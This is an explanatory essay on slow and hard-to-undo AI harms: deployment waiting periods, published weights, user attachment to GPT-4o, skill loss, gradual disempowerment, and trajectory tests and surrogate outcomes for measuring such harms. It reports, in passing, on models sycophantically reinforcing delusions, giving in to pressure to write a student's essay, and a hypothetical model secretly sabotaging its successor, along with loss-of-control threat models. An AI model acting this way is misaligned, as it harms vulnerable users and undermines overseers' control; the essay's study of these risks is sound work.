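Developers can easily overstate the harm of a delay by counting all the benefits of AI instead of only those the new version adds. If the hospital already has an older tool that prevents 18 of those 20 deaths a month, the three-month delay leads to 6 deaths, and even the weaker test is worth waiting for. The same correction applies to harms. If the older tool also erodes doctors' skills, delaying the new one won't protect those skills.

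The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and some people argue that this is true of a pause in AI development. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicts that a pause would end the current momentum of investment and be very hard to recover from. This prediction is speculative, and it is about an industry-wide pause. Investors are unlikely to abandon AI because one company holds back one system for two months.

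The losses from a delay usually build up day by day, and a regulator can limit them by setting an end date, which is impossible for the harm from an irreversible release. This difference favours short delays for completing a specific test. It is much less helpful for slow harms, because a regulator would have to let the losses from delay build up for a year or more to learn anything.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

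In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal waiting period for the most advanced AI models. It is one of five principles for legislation in the piece, and is meant as a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build better AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the period substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the full passage.

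Under the rule, a company could release the new model to millions of customers on the first day, as long as its own researchers didn't use it to build the next one. The proposal therefore does little directly for users who may become dependent on the model or lose skills. Amodei also opposes a general pause, because he thinks it is infeasible, believes it is possible to build AI safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

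#### What it could reveal

A waiting period gives evaluators time to test a model before it affects its successors. The table shows how long it took to discover several earlier harms and abilities, and whether a 90-day wait would have been long enough.

| What came to light | Time needed | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| **The break-in at Hugging Face** | 12 days from the start of the tests until OpenAI made the connection | Yes |
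| **Astra's Critical hacking abilities** | Less than four weeks from suspicion to rating | Yes |
| **Attachment to relationship-seeking chatbots** | Four weeks of regular use | Yes, but only with users |
| **Fewer adenomas found by Polish doctors without AI** | Three months of use | Barely, and only with users |
| **Dosimetrists' slower manual planning** | About six months of use | No |
| **Fewer young people in exposed jobs** | Years | No |

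Delaying a release is a good way to find dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in tests. A delay would also be worth the most for these harms, because a model that secretly sabotaged its successor might do damage that nobody could undo. But the tests themselves have to be safe. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, so testing the same way for longer could have done more damage.

Some problems with AI agents may take longer to find. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes barring companies from using a new model internally for anything but safety testing until a minimum number of days has passed. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It should probably grow as models improve, annawang argues, because problems with large groups of agents, long tasks and memory are harder to bring out in a short test.

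For the slower harms in the table, 90 days would be too short even if the rule did delay public release. Evaluators couldn't observe any loss of skill without users. If they had a trial group, they might see early changes after three months, but they couldn't tell whether the changes would last. Ninety days without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the risk of a rare one is low. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, it would lower the estimated risk only from 20% to 19.8%.

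#### What it could do without revealing anything

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. His case doesn't depend on what evaluators would learn, since the extra time would be useful if people spent it improving their defences.

Delaying a release would probably add only a modest amount of time. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. Researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates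 use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the postponement helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic gained this benefit without having to observe any harm first. But when the harm is dependence or lost skill, a developer has no equally obvious list of repairs to work through.

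Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days even if Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control. He objects, too, that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis helps explain this reluctance, since a company that waits alone bears the full commercial cost while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. A legal requirement for every leading company is therefore a better remedy than voluntary restraint.

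A waiting period could still help with slow harms if researchers used its first day to start a longer study. After 90 days they would have a baseline and perhaps some early signs of harm, and they could follow the same people for another year while the model was in use. The results would come too late to stop that model's release, but the agency could use them to decide how long to delay the model's successors.

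## What makes an AI harm hard to undo

Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step. Few AI deployments are irreversible on the first day, because the developer can usually still switch the system off. But a deployment can become harder to undo if outsiders copy the model, users grow attached to it, organisations forget how to work without it, or whole institutions eventually depend on it. These changes happen at very different speeds, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

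### Copies nobody can recall

A developer can make a release permanent in a day by publishing the model's weights. The developer can later take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't delete a copy on a private server. The owner of that copy can run it offline, change it and pass it on.

The Chinese company Moonshot launched a model in its own apps on October 24, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Before publishing them, while it could still make the model less dangerous, it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that attack flaws in other software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to fears that more autonomous AI will speed up hacking.

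Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot left hacking data out of the training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot could still have kept the weights private for the eleven days after the launch. It published them on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

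Moonshot acted at the right time, but the cut was modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33% on the same test. Anyone with the new weights can also train the model further on hacking material and may recover some of what Moonshot left out. That takes skill and a lot of computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a copy at one byte per parameter fills almost three terabytes. Few people could run a model that size at home, though a criminal group could rent the servers.

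Once the weights are out, people can still limit the damage, for example by fixing the software flaws the model finds. Newer models will also draw ordinary users away from the old one, but this does little to stop attackers, who only need the old one to work.

### Attachment

A deployment can become hard to end even when the developer keeps every copy of the model. OpenAI has had to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates below, except for the restoration, which *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes.

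| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **May 13, 2024** | Released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model for 451 days |
| **August 7, 2025** | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
| **A few days later** | Brought GPT-4o back as an option after protests |
| **Late September 2025** | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, whichever one the user had chosen |
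| **January 29, 2026** | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| **February 13, 2026** | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who ran a creative business, called the model a partner and its sudden loss a huge blow. Wu later collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written over eight months. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28% said that nothing else was as good. (An AI model sorted Wu's posts into these categories, and the checks on its accuracy are unfinished.)

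The protesters were a small minority. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, and the share was higher among users who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

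The second withdrawal probably succeeded because most users had moved on to other models. People still cared about the retirement, and Wu found more posts around it in February than at any other time in the study. But OpenAI had made its newer models warmer, given users more control over their tone, and announced the retirement two weeks ahead, whereas in August it had removed GPT-4o at once. Withdrawing the model became harder as people used it, then easier as they found replacements.

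The delay may have harmed some users. OpenAI had listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so for about six months it kept offering a model it considered worse in this respect. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the protest was evidence of the problem, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This is plausible for some of them, but people also protest when a company takes away a tool they simply find useful.

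In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the time in which companies and regulators can easily change it. He recommends measuring attachment before and during deployment, and keeping the old model available for a while alongside the new one. Among 150 posts from the first two days after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones, so some countries may have less time than others. The sample is small and mostly from one platform, but the findings fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which attachment to relationship-seeking chatbots grew within four weeks.

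If a user's loss is practical, a good substitute restores most of it. A relationship is harder to restore. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate theirs before they lost access to the model in February. Lai recounts earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, and others mourned the loss as a death.

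The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model was retired, and that one supporter had asked OpenAI to publish its weights as an archive. Publishing them would free users from OpenAI's decisions and give researchers a fixed model to study for years. Researchers now lack one, and Naito stopped after 48 hours partly because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without saying so. But once the weights were public, OpenAI could never withdraw the model from the people most dependent on it.

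Software that other companies built on GPT-4o is also slowing its withdrawal. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will stop offering the model to outside developers in January 2027, more than 17 months after it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Organisations that can no longer do without

An organisation that adopts an AI system can usually return to its old way of working for a time, because the staff still know how to do the job. They get slower as they practise less, as the dosimetrists did within months. Then some of them leave, and nobody hires or trains successors. Written procedures go out of date. After some years the organisation could still cancel its contract for the AI system, but it would have no other way to do the work.

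Suppose ten people in a claims office can assess claims by hand, and the office needs six of them to keep running if its AI system fails. Each year 10% of them leave, and the office doesn't replace them. After five years 5.9 are left on average, just too few. If each of them can train one newcomer in two years, and newcomers can then train others, the office can recover as follows:

| Years without replacement | Experts left | Time to get back to six |
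|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5.9 | 2 years |
| **10** | 3.5 | 2 years |
| **20** | 1.2 | 6 years |

Once the last expert has gone, the office has to find teachers elsewhere. The example assumes that the remaining experts have kept their skill, which is optimistic if they have hardly used it for twenty years.

Human skills can start to decline before an AI system can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. If students avoid a profession because of this expectation, employers will find fewer qualified applicants and have more reason to automate.

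Organisations can bring back a lost skill if it survives somewhere. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary, and began teaching it again in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Keeping a skill in practice takes much less effort than restoring it. One member of the hospital's staff did this by planning at least one case a week without the AI.

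Some organisations find it hard to drop a technology because the organisations they work with still use it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that a technology often becomes hard to replace because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, even if it isn't the best one. He gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. A railway that changes its gauge alone can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours, and a hospital that gives up an AI system alone may have similar trouble exchanging records. But this kind of lock-in can end quickly if everyone switches together. In 1886, railways across the American South agreed on a date and converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

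### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find early and correct cheaply, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. His advice is close to the economists' argument for keeping options open.

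Few people in May 2024 predicted that users would campaign to save GPT-4o, which fits the first half of the dilemma well. But OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT, so it fits the second half less well. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, are larger counterexamples to the second half, since both were in use worldwide when governments decided to get rid of them.

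| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| **In use from** | 1923 | About 1930 |
| **Early warnings** | Lead additives kill factory workers in 1924, and doctors warn of a danger to the public | Two chemists predict damage to the ozone layer in 1974 |
| **Turning point** | The United States starts to reduce lead in the 1970s | Governments agree on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| **End of use or production** | Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stops in 2021 | Rich countries end nearly all production by 1996, and other countries by 2010 |
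| **What remains** | Lasting effects on people who breathed in lead as children | An ozone hole over Antarctica that should close in about 2066 |

These cases show that people can remove an entrenched technology. They also support Collingridge's weaker claim that late change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, took almost a century to disappear. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, but this didn't undo the harm lead had already done to people who grew up with it.

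The history of leaded gasoline challenges the other half of the dilemma, that harms are hard to foresee while a technology is still easy to change. Doctors warned of the danger in the 1920s, when switching to another additive would have been fairly easy. Lead stayed in use partly because of ignorance, but also because the industry wanted to sell it and regulators accepted the industry's assurances. Knowing more about AI's harms would help only if somebody had the power and the will to act on that knowledge.

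Governments had advantages with lead and CFCs that they may not have with AI. Scientists could measure lead in blood and ozone in the atmosphere. A few large companies made most of the CFCs. Substitutes did the same job, so people could keep their fridges and cars. Some harmful AI products also have substitutes. A school can replace a chatbot that gives answers with one that gives hints, and pupils will still have a tutor. But someone who depends on a companion chatbot because it never disagrees may not want a version that does.

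Published weights are a worse case than either chemical. Cars burn petrol and fridges eventually leak, so new exposure falls once factories stop production. But weights are files, and people can keep using them forever without using them up.

The two cases are also successes chosen with hindsight. Asbestos is still legal in many countries, and the world still runs mainly on fossil fuels decades after scientists explained the danger. The Montreal Protocol's success doesn't give a developer good reason to assume that someone will fix a slow harm later.

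### Two routes to an unrecoverable loss

The largest hard-to-undo harms that people discuss affect whole societies. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk decisive when an abrupt event would cause the extinction or decline, such as an AI system far more capable than people pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival.

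Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 to illustrate the accumulative version, in which society weakens slowly before it collapses. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, attackers break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. Unemployed people who can no longer tell true reports from false ones may be easier to manipulate, and unrest gives governments a reason for more surveillance.

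In this scenario, fragility becomes locked in. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline, so a good year may be weak evidence about the trend. Before the collapse, people could restore a damaged institution by ordinary means, such as electing a better government or rebuilding a power grid with spare capacity. Afterward, no repair would work, but only because the definition requires the collapse to be unrecoverable. Kasirzadeh gives no timetable, and the year 2040 is part of the story, not a forecast.

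Decisive and accumulative catastrophes call for different precautions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release could prevent a decisive catastrophe. It would do much less to prevent an accumulative one, because thousands of acceptable products might each contribute a little.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss that needs no collapse at all. Their argument has six steps:

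1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
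5. Each system affects the others. A company that grows rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.
6. If enough influence disappears, people may no longer be able to command resources or change what happens to them, and in the worst case may struggle to stay alive.

The second step is the most original. A government that relies on income tax needs productive citizens, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs the soldiers to obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. If AI also runs the police and the army, citizens lose the last protection they had, which was that officers could refuse an order.

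A gradual loss of human influence could look like success for a long time, because the economy might grow quickly and crime might fall while people's share of income and decision-making shrank. To reverse the loss, people would need the political and economic power they had been losing.

#### Whether institutions would adapt

Institutions can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades shaping laws and opinion. Correcting one system may also weaken another. For example, if the state gives an income to everyone who has lost work to AI, it protects them from poverty but makes them dependent on the state.

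The tobacco example also shows that institutions can recover from capture by an industry. Governments taxed and restricted cigarettes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to just over 10%. But this took decades, and millions of people died in the meantime. The voters, doctors and officials involved were also all human, so the example may be a poor guide to institutions that rely on AI. The reply shows that institutions could fail to adapt, but not that they probably will.

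#### Whether people could refuse

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. He finds it implausible that societies would move towards disaster without organised resistance, as they do in both accounts. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He expects skilled professionals who lose work to AI to be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the change would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently.

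Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes AI harms hard to undo. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. They accept that limits on AI could work, but only with wide international agreement, and they expect such limits mostly to delay the harm.

Both sides may be right about different periods. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so refusal is most effective early, before AI can do the job. That is also when the danger is least obvious, as in Collingridge's dilemma. People also sometimes organise in favour of AI. The GPT-4o protest, which reversed a large company's decision within days, was a campaign to keep an AI model, and Jedlička himself expects some groups to defend AI because their income depends on it.

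#### Whether anyone could test it

The argument is hard to test because rapid growth and efficient government could occur under both gradual disempowerment and ordinary progress. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of national income that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws become. They don't say what level of any of these would be dangerous.

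Such figures would show whether AI is replacing people, but the third step also claims that institutions then stop serving people, which is more doubtful. Researchers could test this claim by comparing places or industries where AI has replaced people to different degrees. A city that automated most of its administration and still changed its policies as readily when residents complained would be evidence against the argument. If several cities became less responsive as they automated, that would support the argument long before the loss was permanent.

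So far there is little sign of the broadest change. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of national income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. This offers only limited reassurance about the future, because AI has been able to do most office work for only a small part of that time. Companies also rarely look for such a change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among those that leading developers typically test for.

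## Testing for slow harms before release

Developers usually test a model for days or weeks before they release it, while a slow harm may need months of use to appear. A short test can still provide evidence about such a harm, but only if the developer measures something that changes early and knows how that change relates to the later harm.

### No cases among 3,000 users

Suppose a developer gives 3,000 people an assistant for a month, and none of them suffers a particular harm. The true rate may still be above zero, because a rare harm can miss 3,000 people by luck. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

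highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If a test with 3,000 users finds no cases of a harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm's rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate just under that, a product with 10 million users would still harm nearly 10,000 of them.

The limit covers only harms that appear within the month. If a harm takes nine months of use to appear, the developer would see no cases in that month, even with 3 million users instead of 3,000. When people join a pilot at different times, the limit depends on how many have used the product long enough for the harm to appear. If only 300 of the 3,000 have reached month nine and none of them shows the harm, the limit for a nine-month harm is 1%.

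The rule also assumes that testers recognise every case (if they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%) and that participants resemble the product's future users. A month of testing with healthy adult volunteers provides little evidence about how the product would affect lonely teenagers.

The rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible rate of a harm when a trial finds no cases, doesn't work for harms that also happen without AI. Some of any 3,000 people will become depressed in a given year, so the developer needs a comparison group and far more people. If 1 in 1,000 people would develop a condition anyway, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the product doubles the rate.

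### Acceptable replies, unsafe use

Many safety tests sample a model's replies and check whether any are unacceptable, without following users over time. Li and colleagues argue that this leads to what they call trajectory neglect, in which assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. According to their Trajectory Neglect Thesis, nobody should conclude that a system is safe for sustained use just because the sampled replies were acceptable. This applies even to a test with several turns if the assessor grades only the last answer.

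They blame how easily slow harms are overlooked, since there is no dangerous answer for staff to reproduce and assign to a team, and how hard these harms are to attribute and measure.

Li and colleagues add that repeated use is not in itself harmful. People learn by repetition, and an assistant may help someone feel less lonely. An assessor therefore has to name the adverse outcome before looking for it, instead of treating every long conversation as a warning sign.

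The thesis is hard to dispute as a claim about what evidence can support, but it doesn't show how often acceptable replies add up to harm, so someone still has to test for that. The obvious objection is that such tests are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should match the product's intended role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a personal adviser that remembers its users.

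### How a trajectory test works

A trajectory test judges a long series of interactions instead of single answers. Real people take months to produce such a series, so most tests use a second AI model to play the user. A full test for emotional dependence might go like this:

1. Choose the adverse outcome and the behaviour that could lead to it, such as an assistant presenting itself as better company than the user's friends.
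2. Describe a user with a set vulnerability. She might have just moved to a new city and stopped answering her sister's messages. Instruct a model to play her.
3. Run many turns over several sessions with the assistant's memory switched on. Vary the order in which she reveals things, and include pauses, changes of topic and a session in which she disagrees.
4. Score every reply and look at the direction of change. An assistant that encourages reliance in 2% of its replies in the first session and 20% in the tenth can have the same average as one that does so in a steady 11%, but only the former is getting worse.
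5. Repeat the whole series with one thing changed, for example with memory off, to find out what causes the drift.

The published benchmarks below cover only parts of this. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests for delusion reinforcement with 16 cases of 12 turns each. Spiral-Bench, which *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) adapts, runs for 20 turns, the length of one long evening of chatting, with a simulated user who is curious and suggestible.

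#### Dependence and doing the user's thinking

The broadest test so far used even shorter conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 conversations of at most six turns with ten models. The simulated user had a persona, an ordinary goal and a hidden instruction to cause a failure. At planned points it pushed harder, for instance by mentioning a deadline. Another model then judged whether a particular behaviour had occurred.

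The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the tests for them, but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour in 16.3% of tests, compared with 35.0% in a set of tests on emotional dependence and 22.9% in a set on taking over the user's thinking. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and finally the whole essay, "ready to paste in". Models were also 27 percentage points less likely to suggest steps for users to try by themselves when the user was a teenager.

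Ordinary users will meet these behaviours less often than the percentages suggest, because the simulated user was trying to provoke them. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. Six-turn conversations are also too short to show dependence growing. The benchmark measures model behaviours that could plausibly cause dependence or lost skill, and a developer can use it to compare two versions before release. However, nobody has yet shown that a better score means less dependence a year later.

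#### Delusions and sycophancy

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real transcripts instead of simulated users. The transcripts came from 18 people who reported delusions and other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and scored its reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the new replies never affected what the user wrote.

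Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. In the tests for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, the original replies showed this behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation in which the original replies were bad. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same stretches, it showed the behaviour 50.3% of the time, which is a fairer baseline for measuring progress. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. All these models have since been superseded.

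The main test gave the models at most 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer who tests only short conversations could therefore miss failures that emerge in longer ones. The researchers did not test memory across conversations, which might raise the rate further.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may be enough to produce such a spiral even in someone without a mental illness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more likely she was to firmly believe something false after 100 rounds. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Because the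 user is a mathematical model, the result shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

Sycophancy is hard to score because a kind reply and a flattering one can use the same words. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores warmth separately from substance, and models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive. A single empathy score might have put them near the top.

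### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Most trajectory tests use a model to play the user, so the results depend on whether the simulated user reacts as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) checked one kind of reaction. It took points in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's actual next message with one written by a simulator. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back.

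| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| **Real users** | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** (smaller sample) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real people objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed, while Luna objected equally often in both cases because it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's false claim, real users pushed back 12% of the time and Luna 58%. For example, one user argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

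This is a serious problem for tests of delusion, because a simulated user who corrects her own false beliefs will end a spiral that a real person might have continued, making the assistant look safer than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the real difference between the two columns, but it pushed back about twice as often as people did. Developers therefore need to check each simulator against real conversations. Other AI models did the labelling in this study, which adds some uncertainty to all the figures.

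Simulated users also differ from real people on practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds that the simulators are too cooperative and show too little realistic frustration, which makes AI agents look more successful than they are with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made agents look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting the same amount from every score. Huang also cites a more encouraging experiment by Kirk and others, in which simulated versions of the participants responded to changes in the model much as the participants did.

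Building simulated users from people's old Reddit posts, as *AI Psychosis* (2026) does, can make them more lifelike, but a model that writes like a lonely person doesn't become lonelier. Li and colleagues make the same point about simulated distress, trust and dependence, and conclude that claims about people need evidence from people. Developers have good reason to fix a model that does badly with simulated users before anyone uses it, and to go on to a trial with people once it does well.

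### Predicting the later harm from an early sign

Even a trial with people may have to end before the harm appears. The developer then has to predict it from a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure whether a tumour shrinks because comparing survival would take years.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do. Once you know a person's surrogate result, knowing which treatment she had should tell you nothing more about her final outcome:

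P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment. Suppose W is having an AI tutor, S is a pupil's score after three months on a test taken without AI, and Y is her skill two years later. The criterion holds if two otherwise similar pupils with the same test score have the same expected skill two years later, even if only one of them had the tutor.

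A single short-term measurement rarely captures all of a long-term effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measurements, using older data that include both. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction for the treated group with that for the control group.

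Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, evaluators had assigned people to the programme at random, and later researchers followed their employment for nine years. Athey's team pretended to have only the early results from Riverside and learned the formula from three other places in California.

| Estimate of GAIN's effect on average employment | Percentage points |
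|---|---|
| **Actual effect over nine years** | 6.4 |
| **Effect in the first 18 months, assumed to last** | 11.7 |
| **Surrogate index from the first 18 months** | 6.1 |
| **Surrogate index from the first three months** | 1.1 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so extending the early result would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. After 18 months, the index's estimate was very close to the true effect, though after three months it was much too low.

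The success depended on assumptions that the researchers could check only because they already had the nine-year results. One check failed because the link between early and late employment was somewhat different in Riverside than in the other places. Without the assumption that the early results captured the whole effect, the same 18 months of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

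#### How surrogates fail

The best-known failure comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

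The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also affected the heart in another way, probably by triggering more dangerous rhythms, and the surrogate did not capture that effect. Prentice's criterion rules out surrogates that leave out an effect like this.

A surrogate can also mislead when something else drives both the early and late results. People with a lot of free time may chat more this week and still be subscribers next year, even though chatting didn't make them stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates. In the worst case, a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

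AI research has an example of a surrogate with the wrong sign. In the Turkish school experiment, the plain chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. A developer who used practice scores to predict learning would have chosen the more harmful product.

#### What a surrogate for AI harm would need

Skill loss has to be measured in work done without the AI. At the hospital, planning with the tool got faster while the staff's manual skill seemed to fade, so speed with the tool didn't reveal the loss. The test should also use a task that will matter later, such as planning a difficult case, because a quiz may miss the skill that fades first.

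Dependence is harder to measure. One candidate measure is how people fare when they go without the AI for a week: whether they manage their work, whom they turn to instead, and whether they feel worse. Another is whether they show the pattern Kirk and colleagues found, of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Both are better than hours of use, because a translator who works with an assistant all day may be able to stop easily.

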